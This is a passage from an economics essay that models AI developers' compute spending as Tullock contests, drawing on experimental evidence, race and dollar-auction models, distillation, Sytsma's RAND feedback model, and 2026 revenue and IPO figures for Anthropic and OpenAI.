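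The excess grows with the number of players. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which groups of two overspent by 30 percent, groups of four by 61 percent and groups of nine by 230 percent. The table scales these results up to a prize of 1,000.

| Players | Each spends in equilibrium | Each spends at the observed rate | Total at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 650 |
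| 4 | 188 | 302 | 1,208 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 2,933 |

Each subject spent about a third of the prize, however many opponents they had. In equilibrium, they would have cut back sharply as the group grew. If AI developers behaved the same way, a new entrant would raise total spending by much more than the formula predicts. Each developer would still profit on average if there were two of them, but would lose money on average if there were four.

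One explanation for the overspending is that people make mistakes, and the range of amounts they can choose from leaves more room to err upwards than downwards. In a 2011 experiment by Sheremeta, groups of four competed for a prize of 120 tokens, with each person spending 22.5 in equilibrium. Subjects who could spend up to 60 tokens spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Choosing completely at random would have produced similar averages, 30 and 20. However, subjects with 60 tokens were also richer and may have spent more for that reason.

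Across the 30 studies, overspending rose with the size of subjects' initial funds relative to the prize, though the shape of this relationship is less certain. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments: A Comment on the Endowment Effect*, Chowdhury and Moffatt reanalysed the same data and noted that Sheremeta had fitted a straight line, whereas the theory of mistakes predicts a curve that flattens. They also cite an experiment in which overspending first rose and then fell as funds increased.

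Mistaken beliefs about opponents are a less convincing explanation of overspending, at least for two players. With r = 1, A's best reply is never more than 250, whatever it expects B to spend, so a wrong guess about B can only lead A to spend less. This argument doesn't apply to larger groups, where a player who expects the others to spend too little may have good reason to spend more. But Sheremeta notes that people overspend even when they can see their opponent's choice before choosing.

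Some people also seem to enjoy winning. In another experiment, Sheremeta had subjects compete in 30 rounds for a prize of 120 tokens, then asked them to compete for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent paid to take part, though this may be partly because the experimenter asked them to. Those who paid tended to have spent more in the earlier rounds. If the pleasure of winning is worth w, players act as though the prize were V + w, so w would have to be 72 percent of the prize to explain the median excess. That is plausible for an $8 prize, but for a prize of $1,000 billion, the pleasure would have to be worth $720 billion. A firm's shareholders are unlikely to value winning that much, though a government might value victory over a rival state for its own sake.

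In an experiment by Mago and colleagues, 67 percent of subjects behaved as if they valued doing better than their opponents. This motive seems more plausible for AI developers, since a firm's ability to raise money or hire researchers may depend on its rank.

People may also overspend without noticing, because moderate overspending lowers their expected profit only slightly. If B spends 250, A's expected profit is 250 if it spends the same and 233 if it spends 350. In a winner-take-all contest, a difference that small is hard to notice because chance affects who wins. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by comparing contests for a single prize with contests in which players shared the prize in proportion to their efforts. The equilibrium was the same, but subjects came closer to it when they shared the prize. Developers that divide a market may therefore overspend less than developers that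 compete for one decisive breakthrough.

Price and Sheremeta found that subjects spent less when they had earned their funds than when the experimenter had given them the money. A developer financed by outside investors is in some ways closer to the second case, although investors can refuse to provide more money.

Overspending is less universal in other kinds of contest. In their survey *Experimental Research on Contests*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) report that it is common in all-pay auctions with more than two players but not necessarily in those with two. Subjects in all-pay auctions tend to spend either a lot or very little, whereas the two-player equilibrium spreads choices evenly. They also note that overspending typically declines when subjects play the same simple contest repeatedly. Large training runs are infrequent, so developers have fewer chances to learn this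 way.

The equilibrium predicts the direction of changes in spending better than the amounts. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, finds that total spending rises with the prize and with the number of players, as the theory predicts. It falls as players become less equal, because weaker players cut back. Sheremeta cites support for this discouragement effect in contests with r = 1 and in all-pay auctions. For AI, the prediction that a cost disadvantage would lower total spending is therefore more dependable than the figure of 444.

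### Risk, uncertain prizes and limited budgets

The calculations assume that players care only about their average gain. A developer that could go bankrupt may prefer a smaller budget with a safer result. In theory, risk aversion usually lowers spending, and risk-averse subjects spent less in several experiments. In an experiment by Kong, subjects who disliked losses more than they enjoyed equal gains also spent less, but still more than the equilibrium amount. Cornes and Hartley (2000) write that the effect of many players on dissipation is not fully resolved, especially if the players differ in their attitudes to risk.

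The model also assumes that everyone knows what the prize is worth and what the others pay for compute, but nobody knows what leadership in AI will be worth. Two risk-neutral developers who share an estimate will spend according to it. If both expect 1,000 and the market turns out to be worth 400, each will have spent 250 for an even chance at 400, an average loss of 50. If A expects 1,000 and B expects 500, they buy as much compute as they would if both expected 1,000 and B's unit cost were twice A's, even though they pay the same price for chips. A then also spends less than if both expected 1,000, provided A knows B's estimate.

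Finally, the model assumes each developer can spend its equilibrium amount, but few firms could raise $250 billion for one contest. Suppose r = 1 and B can raise only 150. A's best reply is 237, slightly less than the 250 it would spend against an unconstrained rival, and its chance of winning rises to 61 percent. Total spending falls from 500 to 387. B's spending is limited by what its investors will lend, so a larger prize raises it only if they will lend more.

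## When the prize is not fixed

In the calculations so far, the winner gained $1,000 billion however much the rivals spent, and the loser gained nothing. Either assumption could be wrong for AI. Training may enlarge the market that developers compete for, or hasten a disaster that destroys it. A developer that loses may go bankrupt, or may copy the winner's model and do fairly well. Tullock's formula still gives each rival's chance of winning, but the payoffs change, and so does the amount rivals spend. The examples still use two rivals, r = 1 and amounts in billions of dollars unless stated otherwise.

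### When spending enlarges the prize

Suppose that V = F + bX. Here X is total spending, F is the part of the prize that exists even if nobody trains a new model, and b is the amount that each dollar of spending adds. Player i's payoff is then

payoff_i = (x_i / X) × (F + bX) − x_i = F × x_i / X − (1 − b) × x_i

This is the payoff for a fixed prize F and a unit cost of 1 − b. Growth therefore acts like a discount on compute, and total spending is

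X = F(n − 1) / (n(1 − b))

With F = 1,000 and b = 0.5, A and B together spend 1,000, twice as much as they would for a fixed prize. The prize grows to 1,500, but each developer still expects to keep 250, because total spending and the prize both rise by 500. *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) derives the same spending for two players.

If b is 1 or more, every dollar returns at least a dollar, and the model has no equilibrium because each developer would always gain by spending more. Gui and Dai (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Power Couple?*, where a developer makes its AI as capable as technology allows when the market value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy needed to achieve it.

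Constant returns probably can't last, because developers are likely to find the most valuable uses of AI first. The formula V = k√X reflects this, since quadrupling total spending, X, only doubles the prize, V. Setting k at 44.7 keeps the numbers round. If one company owned both A and B, it would spend 500, the point at which another dollar of spending adds one dollar to the prize. The prize would be 1,000 and the company would keep 500. As rivals, A and B spend 1,125, or 2.25 times as much. The prize rises to 1,500, but they keep only 375 between them, because they spend an extra 625 to increase the prize by 500.

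In *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, Chung (1996) proved that rivals always overspend in this way when r = 1 and the prize grows with diminishing returns. He explains that at the level of spending a single owner would choose, slightly more spending hardly changes the surplus, which is the prize minus everyone's spending. But it gives the developer that spends it a larger share of the surplus, so each rival has a reason to spend more. The excess grows with the number of rivals, and five would spend 3.24 times the efficient amount.

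The size of the excess also depends on decisiveness. The table uses the same prize formula and the values of r given earlier for error rates, Connect Four and Hex.

| r | Total spending | Prize | Both rivals together keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.22 | 259 | 720 | 461 |
| 0.55 | 551 | 1,050 | 499 |
| 1 | 1,125 | 1,500 | 375 |
| 1.25 | 1,531 | 1,750 | 219 |

When r is low, a developer that enlarges the market gains little extra share of it, and half of the growth goes to its rival. In this example, A and B spend too little if r is below 0.5. Nobody has measured r for language models, so it is uncertain whether developers spend too much or too little, although values near 1 or above would mean too much.

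In Chung's model, the loser's effort enlarges the prize as much as the winner's does. That could be true of AI if the loser's research spreads to others, or if its sales staff teach customers to use the technology. Chung points out that this assumption strengthens his finding of waste, because it gives every player's spending some use.

### When spending endangers the prize

Now suppose that each additional billion spent on training adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. With F = 1,000, the expected prize falls by half a billion for each billion spent, so b = −0.5. The same formula gives total spending of 333, a third less than for a fixed prize. The probability of disaster is then 17 percent, compared with 25 percent if A and B ignored the danger and spent 500.

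Fear of disaster therefore restrains the rivals, as it does the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but each rival counts only its own share of the expected loss. If A spends another billion, the expected prize falls by half a billion. A has an even chance of winning, so A bears half of that loss and B bears the other half. With five equal rivals, the developer that spends the money bears a fifth of the loss. No rival counts the harm to people outside the contest. If the disaster would also cost the public 10,000, a 17 percent risk means an expected public harm of 1,667, twice the remaining prize.

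Managers may also believe that their own training is safe and that only their rival's is dangerous. Chowdhury and Sheremeta work through such a contest, taken from Alexeev and Leitzel. Each dollar a player's rival spends reduces the prize by a dollar, but the player's own spending does not reduce it. Each player then spends 200. If both recognised that their own spending reduced the prize just as much, each would spend 125.

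Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits a firm that takes part of the danger into account. In October it filed a prospectus, the document a US company must publish before selling shares to the public. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not slow the pace of development on its own. It will admit outside evaluators, and it wants other measures to apply to the whole industry.

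### What happens to the loser

Let W be the payoff from winning and L the payoff from losing, before the cost of effort. If p is a player's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

p × W + (1 − p) × L − x = L + p × (W − L) − x

Effort can't change the first term, so only the difference between the value of winning (W) and the value of losing (L) affects how much a player spends. With two players, each spends (W − L) / 4.

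If the winner gains 1,000 and the loser loses 500, the difference is 1,500 and each developer spends 375. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected result is a gain of 250 before paying for training and a loss of 125 after. When the prize is fixed, a developer can always avoid a loss by staying out. Here, staying out would be worse than competing, because a developer that spends nothing is certain to lose and ends with −500. If the loser lost 1,500 instead, A and B would together spend 1,250 on a contest whose winner gets 1,000.

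A state that fears domination by a rival may be in this position, and some managers describe their own firms similarly. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and it claims that its business will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

A high cost of losing also makes a limit on training harder to keep. Suppose A and B have agreed to spend 100 each, and A considers secretly spending more. If losing costs nothing, A does best to spend 216, which raises its expected payoff by 68. If losing costs 500, A does best to spend 287, which raises its expected payoff by 175. The gain from cheating more than doubles, even though the difference between winning and losing grows by only half.

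Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe a model by Skaperdas and Gan in which entrepreneurs borrow the money for their research, and the loser goes bankrupt without repaying it. A player therefore pays for its effort only if it wins, so each player spends W / 3, or 333 here, instead of 250. The loser's lenders bear the loss. A government that refunds half of the winner's costs, as governments sometimes do for weapons prototypes, raises spending even more, to 400 each.

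Anthropic's contracts could put its suppliers in the lenders' position. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of computing contracts in the original prospectus, of which 70 percent by value were non-cancellable. By the amended version of November, purchase and lease commitments had reached about $895 billion, against $132 billion in cash and short-term investments (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Anthropic must pay these commitments whether it wins or loses, so they do not in themselves make losing worse than winning. But if its sales collapsed, it could not pay them all from its own funds, and the companies that built data centers for it would share the loss.

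Copying has the opposite effect. Suppose the loser can cheaply imitate the winner's model and earn 300 from it, and the extra competition reduces the winner's gain from 1,000 to 800. The difference between winning and losing is now 500, so each developer spends only 125. Spending also falls if the loser learns from the winner's research. In another of Chowdhury and Sheremeta's examples, the loser's benefit grows with the winner's effort. If the benefit equals that effort, each player spends 200.

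How fast rivals can copy a model also matters, and they have sometimes needed only a couple of years. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports.

### Several prizes and uncertain prizes

When three equal developers compete for a single prize of 1,000, each spends 222. If the prize is split into 700 for first place and 300 for second, each spends 172, and total spending falls from 667 to 517. This assumes that Tullock's formula gives each developer's chance of coming first, and then the chance that each of the remaining two comes second. The second prize adds little incentive because a developer that spends more is also more likely to come first, in which case it doesn't receive the second prize.

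The effect is different if each winner gets a full prize, as when developers win separate markets. Among four developers, total spending is 750 if one of them wins 1,000. It rises to 1,167 if two of them win 1,000 each, and falls slightly to 1,083 if three do. Dissipation drops from 75 percent to 58 and then 36 percent, because the total value of the prizes grows faster than spending. Leppala, an economist who studied contests with several winners, also found higher total effort with lower dissipation, and concluded that dissipation is a misleading measure of waste in such cases.

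AI has at least two large markets of this kind. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises press reports that OpenAI told investors ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, and that Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026, partly because of its coding tool. A developer that falls behind in one market can still do well in the other.

The rivals may also misjudge the prize. Suppose it is worth 1,000 and B knows this, but A's managers believe it is worth 2,000. If each developer knows what the other believes, A spends 444 and B spends 222. A wins two thirds of the time and makes an average profit of 222, slightly less than the 250 it would have made with a correct estimate. A's overestimate reduces B's average profit from 250 to 111, a loss about five times as large as A's.

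Overconfidence about the odds works differently from optimism about the prize. Moderate overconfidence lowers spending in a two-way race but raises it in a larger field. In *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025), each player believes its effort counts λ times as much as it really does. With two players and λ = 2, each spends 222 instead of 250, because each thinks it can win with less. With five players and the same λ, each spends 222 instead of 160, and together they spend more than the prize is worth.

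Investors disagree about what AI developers will earn. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026. When the shares began trading in November, the opening price implied a valuation of more than $2 trillion. An investment manager quoted in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) thought even the lower offer price was too high, given how little anyone knew about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could defend its position. These valuations are not direct estimates of the prize, V, because share prices also reflect a company's chance of winning and its future costs.

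### What developers' revenues show

Developers' sales have grown much too fast to treat the prize as fixed. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). OpenAI has not filed public accounts, and its third-quarter revenue figure comes from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table compares the two companies' most recent quarters, in billions of dollars.

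| 2026 | Anthropic, revenue | Anthropic, operating result | OpenAI, revenue | OpenAI, operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 11.6 | 1.0 | about 6.7 | −10.1 |
| July to September | 17.0 | −0.6 | 10.0 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, where annual accounts are audited but quarterly ones usually are not. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cites a Wall Street Journal report for OpenAI's losses, and OpenAI's second-quarter revenue follows from the reported growth rate. The companies have also calculated revenue differently, so the gap between their revenues is less certain than the growth of each.

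Between the two quarters, both companies' revenues grew by nearly half. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue stayed at about 63 percent, so on these figures neither company grew at the other's expense.

Market share also shifted substantially between the two companies over the full year. OpenAI's revenue a year earlier was about $3.4 billion a quarter. Anthropic's averaged $1.7 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025, about a third of the combined total. If Anthropic had kept that share, it would have earned about $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of $17 billion, so slightly less than half of its revenue that quarter depended on its larger share of the market. OpenAI's share fell from two thirds to 37 percent, yet its sales almost tripled. In a fixed market, that loss of share would have cut its sales by almost half.

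Anthropic's existing customers account for much of the growth. According to The Indian Express, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. These figures don't show where the extra money came from. A firm may have moved some of its budget from OpenAI, or from software and staff unrelated to AI developers.

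Direct rivalry showed up in prices and growth rates. OpenAI cut prices aggressively and won back customers with new models, while Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from over 140 percent to 47 percent. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful relative to the competition, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Growth seems to have resumed. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

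These figures best fit the growing-prize model, with considerable competition over shares. It is harder to tell how much of the growth came from training, because customers might have spent more on AI in 2026 as they learned to use the models, even if the models had not improved.

The accounts give a rough indication of the return on extra spending. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's operating costs (revenue minus operating result) rose by $6.9 billion and its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or 78 cents of new revenue for each dollar of new cost. The same calculation gives 80 cents for OpenAI. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic gained about $1.10 of revenue per dollar of added cost. We would expect a drop below a dollar if rivals spend past the efficient point, but a single quarter is weak evidence. The costs include chips that serve customers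 as well as chips for training, and a model in training this quarter brings in revenue later.

### Productive investment or waste

In *Productive and Unproductive Competition*, Guerra (2019) calls competition unproductive when effort only moves a prize from one contestant to another. Most spending on AI is not unproductive in this sense, because customers get better models out of the contest. Even the developer with the weaker model serves millions of people, and competition between the two developers has lowered prices.

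But effort can be productive and still be excessive, as in Chung's model. His example is US airlines when the government regulated fares and routes. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed with lavish service. Passengers enjoyed the service, so the money was not entirely wasted, but they might have preferred a cheaper ticket. Similarly, a better AI model can benefit customers by less than it cost to train.

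Chung's measure of efficiency counts only the prize and the rivals' costs. For AI, this leaves out an important group, customers, who often gain more from a product than they pay for it. In the example with V = k√X, suppose customers gain an extra 50 cents for each dollar of the prize. The efficient level of spending then rises from 500 to 1,125, which is what A and B spend when they compete. If customers gain more than that, A and B spend too little. With five developers, customers would have to gain an extra 80 cents per dollar of the prize for the developers' spending to be efficient.

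That condition may well hold. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that most of the new value from AI goes to users, because a business can switch between AI suppliers by changing a software setting. Cheaper models also limit what the leaders can charge. When they wrote, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Korinek and Vipra found in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the leading models were close substitutes and that their prices barely covered the cost of running them. Anthropic has since had a wider margin, with revenue in the second quarter of 2026 about twice its computing costs.

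Garicano and Saa-Requejo make a good argument against the latest round of spending in the same essay. In most organisations, they write, replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one adds little, because the obstacles are legal duties, old working habits and a lack of authority. A tax office that uses AI to find fraud must still justify each decision and hear appeals. If their argument is right, users gain a great deal from having AI but much less from the last few billion dollars of training, and only the second gain matters to whether developers should spend more.

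They also doubt that developers can stop reinvesting, since a company that pauses to collect its profits loses its lead. Their example is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. It put all its revenue from the invention into staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue. In the contest model, EMI's spending counts as dissipation, even though hospitals kept the scanners.

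Forecasts of overinvestment are a less reliable guide. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition between AI companies, cites an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that AI firms' annual revenue in 2030 will be $800 billion less than they need. The paper raises the shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion by assuming that chips stay useful for one to three years, rather than the five or six that companies use in their accounts. Such a short life looks doubtful, because Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that rental prices are rising even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the first of which date from 2022. A shortfall would also mean losses for developers and their lenders rather than waste, because customers would still have the models.

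When developers bid up the price of scarce chips, the increase becomes profit for Nvidia, memory makers and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Total spending therefore overstates the resources the contest consumes.

On balance, the case that the spending is productive is fairly strong, which weakens one possible reason to limit training compute. A limit would save A and B money, but their customers could lose more than A and B saved. Risk to people outside the contest changes this result. Suppose customers gain 50 cents per dollar of the prize, so that competitive spending of 1,125 is efficient. If each dollar of spending also imposes 50 cents of expected harm on outsiders, the efficient amount falls back to 500, and A and B again spend 2.25 times that amount. A disaster that cost the public $10 trillion would create this much expected harm if every billion dollars of training raised its probability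 by only 0.005 percentage points.

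## How spending moves over time

In the calculations so far, A and B each chose one budget and then learned who had won. Real developers train one model after another, and each can see how its latest model compares with its rival's before it pays for the next. That decision should depend on the gap between the two developers, not on money already spent on earlier models, which can't be recovered. Unless stated otherwise, the examples still assume a prize of 1,000, two equal rivals and r = 1, with amounts in billions of dollars.

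### The dollar auction

Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) describes a party game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) gives an example in which one player has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. The first player loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. If the first player bids $1.05, the other faces a similar choice. Shubik recommended playing with a large crowd in high spirits, and reported that the bill could sell for more than a dollar.

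Suppose A and B bid for the 1,000 under the same rules, with A at 950 and B at 1,000. A must add 100 to retake the lead. It loses the 950 whether or not it continues, so only the extra 100 matters to its decision. A 10 percent chance of winning 1,000 is worth 100, so A should bid if the chance that B then gives up is above 10 percent. The same calculation applies when the bids reach 5,000, so the bidding does not have to stop at any amount.

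Players who think ahead can still avoid losing money on average. In one equilibrium, whichever developer is behind has a 10 percent chance of giving up at each turn. If A opens with 50, the two together spend 950 on average. They spend more than the prize about 35 percent of the time, and more than twice the prize 12 percent of the time. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proves that under the original rules, no equilibrium has bidders spending more than the prize in total on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. It also finds equilibria in which a third bidder helps. The lowest of the three repeatedly bids above the other two, and all three keep some of the gain.

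AI developers' contracts create large sunk costs. Anthropic, for example, cannot cancel most of its computing contracts, so the main cost of using those chips to train another model is the revenue it gives up by not using them to serve customers. The auction analogy is weaker in another respect, because a bid keeps its full value until the auction ends, while a model loses value as rivals release better ones. A developer therefore has to repeat part of its spending to keep up.

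### Races with several stages

Now suppose the 1,000 goes to the first developer to make two breakthroughs, and each breakthrough is a separate Tullock contest. Economists solve such a game backward from the end. If both developers need one more breakthrough, the next contest decides who gets the 1,000, so each spends 250 and expects a net gain of 250. If A needs one and B needs two, A gets 1,000 by winning the next contest and an expected 250 by losing it. Winning is therefore worth 750 to A but only 250 to B, which would just draw level. Working back one more step gives the opening budgets.

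| Breakthroughs still needed | A spends | B spends | A's chance in this contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two, B two | 164 | 164 | 50% |
| A one, B two | 141 | 47 | 75% |
| A one, B one | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| A one, B three | 14 | 1 | 95% |

The last row comes from a longer race, in which B has fallen further behind. B has nearly given up, so A can spend less. The two-breakthrough race costs 641 on average, compared with 500 for a single contest. If it goes to a third contest, it costs 1,016, slightly more than the prize.

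Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a more general model. The leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Their main model tracks only who is ahead and by how much. The results hold under certain conditions in their second model, which is closer to the race in the table.

*Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) solves the version in which the higher spender is certain to win each contest, making each one an all-pay auction. If B loses the first contest, it stops spending and A finishes unopposed. B would gain nothing by drawing level, because equal bidders in an all-pay auction spend, on average, as much as they win. The two developers spend an average of 1,000 on the first contest alone.

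Konrad and Kovenock's result changes if each breakthrough also earns something, as a new AI model earns revenue until a better one replaces it. Suppose every contest pays its winner an extra 200. When A needs one breakthrough and B needs two, B now wins the next contest 8 percent of the time. When B needs three, it wins the next contest half the time, because A is so likely to win the main prize that neither developer spends anything extra to get it, and they compete as equals for the 200. When both developers start out needing two breakthroughs and the race goes to a third contest, they spend a combined average of more than 2,400 for prizes worth 1,600 in total.

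Laboratory evidence gives the theory limited support. *Racing with uncertainty*, a patent race experiment named after Harris and Vickers's paper, found that level rivals invested more near the end, as predicted. But subjects generally invested more as they progressed, so being level may not have been the reason. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and followers did not give up as the gap widened. A developer that falls one model behind may therefore keep spending about as much as the leader, rather than the third of the leader's spending predicted in the table.

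### How followers keep up

A follower also has a better chance than the race model suggests if it can reach the leader's position cheaply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* separates two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is the fall in the cost of reaching a given capability. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is the improvement in the model that a given budget can buy.

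At Gundlach and colleagues' rates of progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can train the leader's current model in about 20 months without spending more, though by then the leader has a better one. Shared progress therefore limits how long the leader alone has a given capability, even though it doesn't change the odds in Tullock's formula.

The follower gains on the leader only if some method helps the follower more than the leader. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, looked for such methods, starting from the position of several Chinese developers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

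Better ideas are unlikely to close a gap of that size. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and developers use most of the compute they pay for on experiments. The richer developers also offer higher salaries. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

Copying other people's methods is faster. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced their own within months. DeepSeek's version may have used a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. However, a developer that copies a method still has to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes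 might take three months. Meanwhile, the leaders keep improving, and they can copy the followers' methods too.

Epoch AI found a clearer advantage for followers in distillation, here meaning training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, though distillation was only part of the method. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. But distillation works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time, scored 72 percent on a test of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion scored 62 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent.

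Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute, but probably not a tenfold one. If it makes up for a threefold disadvantage, the follower's delay falls from 20 months to 11, and with r = 1, the follower's chance of beating the leader rises from 9 percent to 23 percent. The leader can limit distillation by keeping its best models for itself or for selected customers, but doing so means giving up sales.

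Copying also shifts spending toward later contests. In the two-breakthrough race, suppose the loser of the first contest has an even chance of copying the winner's breakthrough before the next one. Winning the first contest is then worth half as much, so each developer spends 82 on it instead of 164. But the chance that the race ends with a contest between equals, the most expensive kind, rises from 25 to 63 percent, so average total spending falls only from 641 to 570.

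### When a lead feeds itself

A developer that wins customers can use their money to buy more compute. Suppose A and B can spend only a fixed fraction of last year's sales on training, and their market shares follow Tullock's formula. The ratio of their budgets next year is this year's ratio raised to the power r. With r = 1, a twofold lead stays twofold. Over five years, it shrinks to less than 4 percent if r is 0.55, the value measured in Connect Four, and grows to more than eightfold if r is 1.25, the value for Hex. Outside investment weakens the link between sales and budgets, because a follower with good prospects can raise money beyond what it earns.

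Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models such loops between two economies. It assumes that AI can do any work a person can. The model follows three gaps between leader and follower: the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap is a difference in logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, two equations describe the competition:

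yearly change in quality gap = λ_x × quality gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × deployment gap

Here λ_x and λ_z are negative if imitation closes the gaps. The parameter β measures how much a country's AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much better AI increases deployment. If both λs are negative, the lead grows when

β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z

Suppose both λs are −0.2 and the leader starts 10 percent ahead in both quality and deployment. If β and ρ are 0.1, its lead shrinks to about 1 percent after 20 years. If they are 0.3, the lead grows even though imitation steadily erodes it, and the leader ends up with twice the follower's quality and deployment.

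If the leader doesn't have enough chips to deploy its AI as widely as it wants, its lead comes to depend on the hardware gap. The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, at a rate μ. If capital adjusts quickly and the quality and hardware gaps would each fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the lead grows when β × μ exceeds 0.2 × (0.2 − μ). Sytsma considers values of μ from 0.003 to 0.1. The lower value roughly matches current investment, since worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4 percent of world output. The higher value would require an effort on the scale of wartime mobilisation. At the lower value, the lead fades for every β that Sytsma considers, but at the higher value it grows if β is above 0.2. A shortage of chips can therefore hold the leader back at first but protect it later, if it invests heavily enough.

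AI that speeds up AI research makes λ_x positive, because the economy with better AI then improves it faster. Any positive value eventually makes the lead grow. Sytsma's highest value, 0.5, assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

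Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run, with random parameters and head starts of three to 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. This gap was more common with longer head starts. When capital adjusted quickly, it appeared in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a 24-month head start.

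These shares are weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because they depend on the range chosen for λ_x. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so AI research was assumed to be self-reinforcing, in expectation, in five eighths of the runs. Without that assumption, a 100-fold gap is rare in the model. Of the 2,024 runs that reached one, 1,942 included the assumption. The other 82 came from the remaining 1,500 or so runs, a rate of about 5 percent.

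A follower that acts late also does better if AI does not improve itself. In further simulations of the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, the follower intervened once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength package of measures, which restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research, prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the runs without self-improving AI but only 6 percent of those with it. A stronger package prevented the gap in only 12 percent of the runs with self-improving AI. Strong action taken early prevented it in about a quarter of those runs, so acting sooner helped more than acting more forcefully.

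The main difference from a contest is that neither economy in the model chooses its spending in response to the other. In a contest, a discouraged follower would invest less, which would make the gap grow faster, and a leader that relaxed would make it grow more slowly. Sytsma also notes that if larger gaps made catching up easier, the gap would approach a very large but finite size instead of growing forever.

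### Contest or investment boom

Spending on AI compute has grown rapidly, but an ordinary investment boom could also explain much of the increase. According to *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, demand for AI computing power has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If hardware improved at the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, spending must have grown about 3.6-fold a year.

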